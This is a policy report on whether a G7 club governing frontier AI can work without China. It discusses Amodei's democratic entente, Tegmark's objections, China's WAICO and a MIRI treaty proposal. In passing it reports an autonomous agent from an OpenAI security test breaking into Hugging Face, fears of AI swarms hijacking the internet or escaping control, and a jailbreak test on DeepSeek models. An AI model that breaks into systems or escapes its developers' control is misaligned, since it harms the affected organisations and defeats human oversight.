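# Can a G7-based AI governance club work without China?

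## What a G7 AI club would be, and what it would mean for it to work

The Group of Seven, or G7, is an informal forum of seven rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part in its meetings. During 2026 the group's leaders and ministers discussed governing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems together, through common rules for the companies that build them, shared warnings about accidents, and some agreement on which countries may use them. China, which is second only to the United States in AI, is not a member and would have no vote. People disagree about whether such a club can work largely because they expect it to achieve different things.

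### How the G7 works, and why China is not in it

The leaders of six of the G7 countries first met at Rambouillet, outside Paris, in 1975, and Canada joined the next year. The group has no founding treaty, no permanent secretariat and no means of punishing a member that breaks a promise. Each calendar year, one country holds the presidency, hosts the summit and supplies the staff. France holds the presidency in 2026, followed by the United States in 2027.

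The G7 decides by consensus, so any member can veto anything issued in the group's name. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (2026), the French president counted nine statements that the leaders adopted unanimously at the Évian summit in June, on subjects from cancer to migrant smuggling. None was specifically about advanced AI, but the leaders did ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how it could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

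When consensus fails, the presidency can still publish a summary under its own name, which commits nobody else. France did so on 20 October, after an online meeting of digital ministers, because the United States would not join a common text, according to a Politico Europe report relayed in UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026). The Japanese editor 春夏冬 noted in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026) that France could list a new high-level group on AI security only as an option. France's summary also named four G7 channels that already touch the subject: working groups on digital technology and on cybersecurity, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and central banks, and a diplomats' cyber group. Competition regulators also meet, as shown by a 4 December notice from France's Autorité de la concurrence, *G7 French Presidency hosts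 Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

China has the world's second-largest economy, so size does not keep it out. The existing members decide whom to admit and have never published conditions for joining. They also see the group as political. Macron called "liberal democracies with developed economies" the DNA of the G7. The members once applied this description loosely to include Russia, which belonged to the group from the late 1990s until they suspended it in 2014 for annexing Crimea.

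The group does talk to China now and then. On 11 June 2026 G7 members, partner countries and China held a videoconference on global economic imbalances, which by Macron's account was the first of its kind in over 20 years. On AI, though, some members want China outside on purpose. Macron spoke of keeping the most advanced models from "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes", and Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, described all seven leaders as united in wanting China not to win the race in AI and quantum computing. Beijing objects to the whole approach. China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that her country opposed closed and exclusive groupings in the field, as reported in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

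Both sides do have seats in the G20, a wider forum of large economies. Its leaders are due to meet in Miami later in December. The United Kingdom then takes over the presidency, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use the year to reach an international AI pact, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico.

### Clubs and club goods

A residents' swimming pool is a club in the economist's sense. Households that pay a fee and follow the pool's rules get a key to the gate. Swimming is the club good, meaning a benefit that members can withhold from everyone else. The gate keeps out people who haven't paid, and a household that keeps breaking the rules can lose its key. Some neighbours will accept the rules to get in, but a neighbour who has built his own pool has no such reason to accept them.

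A club of states sets rules for its members and gives them a benefit that it withholds from others. The benefit has to outweigh the burden of the rules. A G7 AI club could offer access to models and chips, and information about threats. China has its own AI developers and chip makers. What the club could get from China depends heavily on how good their models and chips are, and on whether China would still prefer access to the club's.

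### Models, weights and compute

The AI models at issue are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train a model by running it on enormous amounts of data and adjusting these numbers until the output improves. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model at the frontier this year may be ordinary in two years. Governments have not agreed on where to draw the line between frontier models and the rest. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) explains that US officials designate "covered frontier models" through a classified process under an executive order of 2 June 2026. Allies may therefore not know exactly where the US government has drawn its line.

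What a government can do about a model depends heavily on who holds the weights. Many developers keep the weights and run the model on their own servers. They can cut off any user at any time, so a club can withhold these models from outsiders. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the open-weight model and alter it, including by training away its safeguards. Nobody can recall the copies, so a club can't withhold an open-weight model from outsiders, whoever made it.

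Compute is the processing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Chips are physical, so they are easier to count and to stop at a border than software. But developers can also rent compute remotely. When the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China on 16 November, it included overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent processing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

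### What the members could share

Common rules for developers already exist in a non-binding form. Under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023, companies report voluntarily on how they follow a shared code of conduct. By 春夏冬's count, 19 organisations answered in the first round in April 2025 and 31 had answered the revised questionnaire by October 2026, while 69 countries and the European Union belong to a "friends group" that supports the process. Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts at Évian nonetheless left the process out. Rules are a poor club good in any case, because outsiders can copy a published code without joining. To penalise outsiders for ignoring the rules, members would have to make compliance a condition of something else, such as the right to sell in their markets.

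Information about risks and incidents is easier to hold back. It includes safety test results, new ways around a model's safeguards, and alerts that a system has done something dangerous. In July the model-sharing platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI later said that its own models had done this during an internal security test, according to topontiki.gr's *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026). Other governments would want to hear of such an event within hours. Better sharing of alerts was one of three commitments that Macron said he had secured from some 50 political leaders, AI companies and researchers on 9 November, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Sharing alerts only among members is awkward, however, because a warning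 about an attack tool may do the most good when everyone exposed to the tool receives it, including rivals.

Frontier access is permission to use, test or study a frontier model, often before or beyond its public release. A bank's security team might use one to find holes in its own software, and a government institute might test one for dangerous abilities. Under the US order of June, developers can voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days with a model before release. Access is the strongest good a club can offer, because the developer can simply refuse a customer, but the G7 as a group has little control over it. The leading models inside the club come mostly from American companies, and in June the US government barred all non-Americans from two of them, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (ABC News, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*,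 2026). At Évian the leaders discussed a way around such limits for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies.

A country can be inside one of these arrangements and outside another. The June order excluded six G7 members from frontier access, although all six belonged to the group that wrote the Hiroshima code. China has no part in G7 rule-making, yet Chinese and American officials have discussed a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, which VOA described in mid-November as not yet operational. Chip supply chains involve yet another group of countries. Only three of the ten countries that signed the US-led San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains in November (the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan) belong to the G7. "Excluding China" could therefore mean several policies, and an argument for one does not automatically support the others.

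### Verification

Whatever the members share, they will want to know whether the others keep their commitments. Verification means checking whether a state keeps a rule, using evidence that does not depend on that state's word. Neither a company's own answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire nor a minister's assurance counts as verification. The evidence might come from inspectors in a data centre, outside auditors, or satellites and intercepted signals, which diplomats call national technical means.

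The rule also has to be in writing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But no written statement from the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so an inspector would have no text to check conduct against.

Governments can check companies more easily at home, where they have legal power over them, but even domestic checking is at an early stage. Six American companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls and audits at the end of September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with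 signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### Three tests of "working"

The home test is whether the club makes its members' own developers safer. Good evidence would be a dangerous ability that testers caught before release, or a release that a company delayed because of a club rule. Evidence that governments kept their promises is weaker. Kirton puts G7 members' compliance at 74% for the AI and quantum commitments from the 2018 and 2025 summits, and at 91% for the digital commitments from 2025 alone. Those figures are respectable for a group that cannot enforce anything, but a group that needs unanimity may promise only what its members already planned to do. In that case, a high score is weak evidence that any model is safe.

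The outsider test is whether the club changes what outsiders do. China or a third country might adopt the club's testing methods, or hold back a risky model, to gain something from the members. The club has to cause the change, which is hard to establish, and the change can be for the worse. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. China could have been reacting to Western clubs, or it might have built the organization regardless.

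The shared-danger test is whether the club lowers the danger that all countries face. Some harms from AI stay within a country, but a self-spreading cyberattack, an engineered disease or a system that escapes its developer's control would not. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), backed by states and companies, calls the risks of frontier models "inherently global" and says that no single state, company or organisation can manage them all.

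A club could pass the home test and fail the shared-danger test. Suppose the members forbid their developers to release any model that can break into computer networks until independent testers have spent three months on it. The companies obey, and the testers find faults. But a developer in a non-member country sees the delay as a chance to catch up, skips its own checks and publishes an open-weight model that is just as capable. Criminals can then use it to attack hospitals anywhere, including in the member states.

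Suppose, for illustration, that without a club, members' models have a 4% chance of causing a worldwide disaster each year, and outsiders' models have another 4%. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or about 7.8%. Now suppose the club halves the members' risk to 2%. If outsiders rush and their risk rises to 7%, the total becomes 1 − 0.98 × 0.93, or about 8.9%, and everyone is worse off than without the club. If the outsiders' risk stays at 4%, the total falls to about 5.9%.

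In that last case the club has lowered the shared danger without changing outsiders at all, so it can do some good without China's cooperation. For that to happen, the members' own models must be a large enough source of the danger, and outsiders must not respond by cutting corners on safety. The first condition is at least plausible. The Hugging Face breach began in an American company's own test, and the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with China's 15%, according to the UN scientific panel's figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. The second condition is much harder to judge.

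### Timeline, June to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs an executive order on frontier models | Tanner and colleagues |
| 8–14 June | Anthropic takes down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government bars non-Americans from using them | ABC News |
| 11 June | G7 members, partner countries and China hold a videoconference on economic imbalances | Macron |
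| 15–17 June | G7 leaders meet in Évian and discuss a trusted-partner scheme | The Straits Times |
| 6–7 July | The UN holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva | Tanner and colleagues |
| 17–20 July | China hosts the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai | Tanner and colleagues |
| By 30 September | Trump and six AI companies sign a voluntary safety accord | Mascellino |
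| 20 October | G7 digital ministers meet online; France publishes a chair's statement | 春夏冬 |
| 4 November | France's digital minister tells the Senate that the United States has declined a G7 group on frontier AI | topontiki.gr |
| 9 November | Macron gathers about 50 leaders, companies and experts on AI risk, in Paris and online | NDTV |
| 15 November | The State Department announces the San Francisco Declaration | VOA |
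| 20 November | Bessent says that Trump and Xi agreed on human involvement in military AI decisions | The Straits Times |
| 3 December | The White House and the six companies set dates for carrying out their accord | CNA |
| 4 December | France's competition authority publishes its notice of a G7 summit on inputs into AI | Autorité de la concurrence |
| Later in December | G20 leaders are due to meet in Miami | enikos.gr |

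## The case for a club of democracies that keeps China out

The best-known argument for leaving China out comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes an "entente" of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from their adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to become militarily superior and would share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support.

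Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, describes how the coalition would work. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their rules on dangerous models, cooperate to catch terrorists who try to build biological weapons with AI, and defend each other against hostile AI. Each member would have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would start with democracies and then admit less like-minded countries that met its standards. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," Amodei wrote, so he would exclude China at first but doesn't rule out admitting it later.

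Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would gain commercially from some of these policies, but the argument might still be right. It has several premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

### Why it matters who is ahead

The argument starts from the democracies' lead in AI. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) puts the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

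Amodei thinks this matters because he expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power. He imagines a data centre with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses. A government could, for example, put 10 million to work on weapons research and another 10 million on making drones. He compares a country with such a system facing a rival only three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

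He also worries that an authoritarian government could use AI to repress its own people. Surveillance and repression have always needed human enforcers, who are limited in number and sometimes refuse orders, but AI could do much of their work. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and why a slightly better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. This criticism is fair when applied to the Marines comparison, which assumes a three-year gap, while Anthropic itself estimates the present gap in months.

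The magazine Current Affairs objects to the moral half of the premise. It argues that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and would hand great power to an American military that the magazine does not trust. Amodei has a partial answer. He wants courts or a legal review panel to be able to switch off autonomous weapons. He also wants to ban the use of such weapons inside the United States and end the bulk purchase of citizens' data for surveillance. He would require similar safeguards of every member of the coalition. But the other members could do little to hold the United States to them, because it supplies most of what the coalition has to share.

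### How a lead could buy safety

Anthropic argues that a close race makes AI development less safe. If Chinese developers are only weeks behind, American companies will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to impose rules that might lose them the lead. A developer that is comfortably ahead can delay a release until testing is finished.

A lead also gives defenders a head start. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws on its own. Anthropic says Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. This is the paper's most concrete example of a lead improving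 safety, although it comes from a company describing its own product.

Anthropic adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. A US government testing centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But these figures are about misuse and don't show that American developers are better at controlling systems that act on their own. The Hugging Face breach suggests that American developers have trouble with that too.

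The democracies can pause to work on safety without falling behind only for as long as their lead lasts. If they are nine months ahead and both sides normally advance at the same speed, a six-month pause would leave them three months ahead, while a one-year pause would leave them three months behind. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls on chips and copying could extend the lead to between 12 and 24 months, which would allow a much longer pause.

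The country in the lead also has to choose to use its lead for safety. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposes slowing down and has said that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that tries to extend its lead as fast as possible gets the military advantage that Amodei describes, but not the extra time for testing.

### What access would give a rival

If a lead in AI is worth having, letting a rival use the best models could erase it. Anthropic says that the Chinese military already buys commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It expects that a government could deploy a new capability of this kind within weeks. It also regards Chinese labs as controlled by the Communist Party, so on this view a Chinese company's promise to use a model only for civilian work would offer little assurance.

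Access would also help Chinese developers build their own models, because it would make distillation easier. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this with American models.

The argument for keeping China out is about not sharing AI capabilities, so the two sides can still talk. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and one government can warn another about a dangerous failure without handing over the model that failed.

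The case depends, however, on exclusion having a large effect, and Anthropic's own evidence on this is mixed. The company credits export controls with holding China back, but it also says that Chinese labs have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting foreign data centres and distilling American models. In one case, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Anthropic concludes that governments should close the loopholes. Someone less optimistic could conclude that there will always be loopholes, and that the club would suffer the diplomatic harm of excluding China but get only part of the benefit.

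### What Amodei, Hassabis and the leaders said at Évian

Amodei took his case to the G7 leaders at a closed lunch on 17 June, with Trump present. He and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led coalition to set rules for AI (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). The lunch produced nothing binding. According to InfoCom's *Οι επικεφαλής Anthropic, OpenAI και DeepMind ζητούν συνεργασία στην AI* (2026), Amodei asked the democracies to "resist the temptation" to split, though he acknowledged efforts to keep AI systems from unsafe recipients.

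It is less clear what Amodei wanted to deny China. The fullest accounts go back to CNBC, which cited an unnamed source. The Indian Express's *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition* reports that he asked for cooperation on access to frontier models, and for a trade in chips and critical components "that excludes China", wording that applies the exclusion only to hardware. In PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules*, the exclusion could also cover access to models. Both articles attribute the words about China to Amodei rather than to Hassabis.

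The leaders were receptive. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. China came up several times in the discussion, partly because it has the energy supplies to build powerful models, according to notes that a participant shared with Politico (*West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*, 2026). Macron promised a platform on which "a couple of democracies" would define standards. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe and the United States had "shared security interests and a common responsibility to lead". Victor Riparbelli, who runs the British AI company Synthesia, told Politico that the G7 countries and their allies had to win the AI race.

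Many of those in the room had another reason to talk about China. Washington had cut their countries off from Anthropic's newest models days before, and a common rival gave them a good argument for restoring access. Unnamed sources told The National (2026) that anyone who didn't want China to catch up should let trusted partners "exchange innovations". Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister and a guest at the summit, argued that democracies needed AI models to protect their critical infrastructure. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Fortune (2026) that Macron was trying to play China off against the United States to gain leverage.

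The warmth at Évian is good evidence that the leaders wanted American models and did not want China to win, but weaker evidence that they had agreed on what to withhold from China or who would pay for withholding it.

### Whether a small group agrees faster

Amodei expects democracies to be "naturally amenable" to joining, because they already share the values the coalition would write into its rules. Democracies also have long practice in sharing intelligence with each other, and would be reluctant to share the same material with a rival's security services. A forum that included China would have to settle or set aside arguments about surveillance, censorship and military power before it could discuss technical questions.

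This is plausible as a comparison, but the G7's record in 2026 gives it little support. Politico reported that ministers would meet in September to shape Macron's platform. When they met in October, a disagreement between allies blocked a common text, and China had no part in it. Commercial competition is one source of such trouble, even among democracies that share political values. In June, Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, had warned that American companies could become "unassailable" in other countries by owning the standards and enforcing them.

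### Offering the rules to others later

The last step is to use the lead to bring others in. Amodei wants to make joining steadily more attractive and staying out less so, until countries that don't share the founders' politics accept the rules to get the benefits. Anthropic reasons similarly about China itself, arguing that safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage, because Washington then has more to offer Beijing and more to threaten it with.

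Amodei returned to the subject in September, after the Hugging Face breach, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He now wanted companies to improve their models more slowly and proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would "attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

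Amodei's September essay changed part of his earlier view. In June, outsiders could gain cooperation by meeting the coalition's standards. He now also wanted democracies to approach governments that had not met them, and he wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order, so those talks could start before the club was finished. Falcucci's *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* points out that Amodei mentioned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons without either joining the other's alliance. Those talks are an awkward precedent for bargaining from a large lead, though, because they began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in long-range missiles.

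He still wanted China to remain behind in AI. In the essay, he also told policymakers not to sell China advanced chips, to crack down on smuggling and unauthorised distillation, and to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Soon afterwards, he told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China", according to Shultz (2026), *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Falcucci doubts that Beijing will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger".

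Slowing down also conflicts with staying ahead, a tension Kumari says Amodei acknowledges. If Anthropic is right that Chinese labs depend heavily on copying American models, a slower frontier would give them less to copy and so slow them somewhat too. But their work that doesn't depend on copying would continue at full speed. The democracies could therefore slow down on their own for a while, but a long slowdown would require either a very large lead or China's agreement.

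### Tegmark's reply

The physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024) that the entente strategy was a mistake whatever one's politics, and bad for American national security. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Tegmark wrote that Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, used the word "entente", while others privately called the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

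Tegmark argued that, unlike in an ordinary arms race, the winner of a race to build AI far more capable than people would be no better off than the loser if nobody knew how to control it. The country that built it first would lose control of it, and the resulting disaster would start there but harm both countries. Tegmark believed that developers were closer to building such systems than to controlling them. He wanted each power, out of self-interest, to impose binding safety standards on its own companies and to develop AI tools that people can control.

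This argument is harder to answer than the complaints of Bauschard or Current Affairs because someone could accept it and still agree with everything Amodei says about the Chinese government.

Defenders of the entente answer that stopping isn't realistic. Amodei wrote in September that if careful developers don't build the technology, they may leave it to authoritarian powers. Tegmark has since described people in this camp as believing that superintelligence is inevitable and so preferring that their own group build it first. If it is inevitable, the choice is between a close race and one with a comfortable leader, which would give safety researchers more time. Amodei argues that earlier models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how capable systems go wrong, but that they can learn this from today's models. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

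His account of the Hugging Face breach nonetheless supports part of Tegmark's case. He wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he feared that within six to 12 months a comparable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If so, the danger could arrive before the democracies had used up even the lead that Anthropic hopes for, and it would come from their own laboratories. The breach shows that being ahead of China doesn't protect against losing control, although it doesn't show that control is impossible. The case for the entente therefore depends on how the leaders use their time.

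### What would have to be true

Later evidence can count for or against this case on several points of fact:

- The democracies' lead has to last long enough to be useful. A gap of a few months that keeps shrinking would leave little time for extra testing.
- Members have to be able to protect the lead. If smuggling, rented chips and distillation continue despite tighter rules, or if open-weight models soon offer the same abilities to everyone, exclusion achieves much less.
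- The leading companies and governments have to spend some of the lead on safety, for instance by delaying a release that testers consider dangerous.
- Researchers have to be able to turn extra months into better control. Serious incidents that continue despite slower development would favour Tegmark.
- Access to frontier models has to help a rival's military and developers more than it would help everyone's safety. Chinese testers who found faults that American testers had missed would be evidence on the other side.
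- The G7 has to reach agreements that a wider group could not, and its largest member has to sign them.
- Outsiders have to value the benefits of joining more than their independence. Evidence that exclusion leads China to build a rival system, or to cut corners on safety, would count against the case.

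## The case that a regime needs China inside it

Tegmark wanted each power to restrain its own developers out of self-interest. Other critics want the powers to agree on restraints together, with China helping to write the rules. Some argue on safety grounds that an escaped AI system or an engineered disease can cross borders, so rules that leave out a capable developer don't reduce the danger it poses. Others argue on grounds of legitimacy that seven rich countries have no authority over anyone else, and that countries with no say in the rules have little reason to follow them.

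The safety and legitimacy arguments support different institutions. For safety, a regime needs the few countries that can build dangerous systems, at present mainly the United States and China, but for legitimacy it needs nearly every country, including those with no frontier developers.

Even if the safety argument is right, a club without China could still reduce the risk of disaster. Suppose again that members' models and outsiders' models each carry a 4% chance of causing a worldwide disaster every year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 56%. If the club eliminated its members' risk entirely and outsiders' risk stayed the same, the chance would fall to about 34%. That would be a large improvement, but members could do little about the remaining risk by regulating themselves.

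### What Beijing asks for

The Chinese government relies mostly on the legitimacy argument. Its State Council Information Office published a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, on 17 June 2026, the last day of the Évian summit. The office wrote that global governance "cannot be dominated by a select few developed nations" and that "exclusive governing clubs" were losing their foundation. It argued that rules win wide recognition and a solid legal basis only when all countries take part as equals, preferably through the United Nations. It also accused some countries of stretching the idea of national security to hold back other countries' technology.

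Chinese officials applied this to AI at the launch. Zhao Haibing, a vice chair of China's top economic agency, criticised "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches to tech development", according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). Quartz reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi invited every country to join a new AI organisation. The G7 was discussing trusted partners that same week, which made it easy for Chinese officials to draw a contrast.

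President Xi Jinping gave the fullest statement of China's position on 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, and for constant work on "measures to forestall loss of control". He acknowledged, at least in words, the danger that the safety argument is based on. But most of the speech was about spreading the technology. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, and cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings.

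Those promises are modest, with 1,000 training places a year for the whole developing world. In *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), the British policy institute Chatham House saw a similar tension in the white paper between global ambition and financial restraint.

Xi also promoted the new AI organisation at the 2025 summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), to which both China and the United States belong. He chaired the November 2026 summit in Shenzhen, where Trump told the leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Daily Jagran (2026) contrasted this with Xi's remark in July that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and not one country's solo performance.

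Trump's refusal to negotiate any worldwide rules helps China diplomatically, because Beijing can present itself as the side open to negotiation without having to show which limits on its own developers it would accept.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's main institutional proposal is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang put forward in Shanghai in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. Eight more countries, including Vietnam and Iran, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). In *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described WAICO, which has its seat in Shanghai, as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the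 UN Charter.

Any state can join WAICO, whatever its political system. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 countries that had signed by the end of July, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. None of the 37 is a G7 member. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that together they account for nearly half of the world's population and territory.

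WAICO's council of member states takes decisions, and a secretariat carries them out. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, two-thirds of the members must attend for a vote to count. If members can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes would be enough if all 20 voted (Magliveras puts the number at 13). Other members could therefore outvote China, whereas any G7 member can block a text issued in the group's name. But China hosts the organisation and has far stronger AI developers than most other members. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will be truly pluralistic or will spread Chinese-led standards.

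The organisation has three priorities: training people and widening access to AI in developing countries, matching those who need AI with those who can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. On safety, members pledge to reduce risks and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". Neither SESEC nor the Chinese foreign ministry mentions a duty to test models before release, report accidents or admit inspectors.

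Many governments want what WAICO promises. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the UN's Geneva meeting in July, governments were the only group to rank AI capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. This supports the legitimacy argument, since the G7 has paid less attention to what poorer countries want. But a body that includes everyone, and so reflects most governments' priorities, may spend little time on loss of control.

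Western observers have mostly been sceptical. Experts at a private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They also said it had no Western members and few African ones, but in fact ten of the first 29 signatories were African. A commentary for CEIAS, a Central European research institute, found China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far, but warned Europeans to watch which countries joined after Serbia.

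The safety argument counts against WAICO even more than against a G7 club, because WAICO lacks the United States, which has far more computing power for AI than China does. WAICO's membership is open, but that doesn't help while the American government chooses to stay out.

### Scoring WAICO against the clubs

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares the planned organisation with 14 other bodies and agreements. The researchers, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored WAICO from China's proposals before any country had signed the agreement.

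They rated how open each body was, from 0 for a closed club to 1 for universal membership. They then read its founding texts and gave each of several principles a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how strongly the text emphasised it. Five of those scores went into a measure of what the body is for:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The result can range from −2, for a body concerned only with rights and safety, to +3, for one concerned only with the other three principles. A separate score out of five gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

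| Body or agreement | Membership breadth | Orientation | Machinery (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit (2023) | 0.60 | −1.0 | 2 |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | 0.30 | −1.5 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, because apart from a declaration China issued in 2023, they found nothing else that combined universal membership with a focus on sovereignty and development. They predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries and set no political test for entry, and both predictions have held so far. The signed agreement has also added much of the structure that WAICO lacked. WAICO now has a charter, a secretariat, voting rules and a list of members, and would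 score perhaps 4 out of 5.

However, the position is less clearly empty than they suggest. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics also has universal reach and a positive orientation score, so the position is empty only if the boundary lies above +1.

The formula also doesn't show how much weight WAICO gives to safety. A body that fully emphasised sovereignty, development and openness, and gave half marks to both rights and safety, would score 3 − 1 = 2. One that fully emphasised only sovereignty and development, and ignored rights and safety, would also score 2. Because the formula subtracts safety from development, it treats them as opposites, although a government could want both. China attended the Bletchley summit, held by the British government in 2023 to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, and signed its declaration. This is a counterexample to a neat division into two camps.

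### A treaty with Washington and Beijing at its centre

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty based on the safety argument alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task until researchers know how to do it safely. They think this could take decades.

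Scher and colleagues argue that a smaller group wouldn't be enough because developers outside it would catch up. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably do so within a couple of years. By the same reasoning, a G7 club that stopped would gain little more time than the United States alone, because its nearest outside competitor would still be Chinese. Scher and colleagues therefore want the two countries to stop together and use their combined influence to bring in everyone else.

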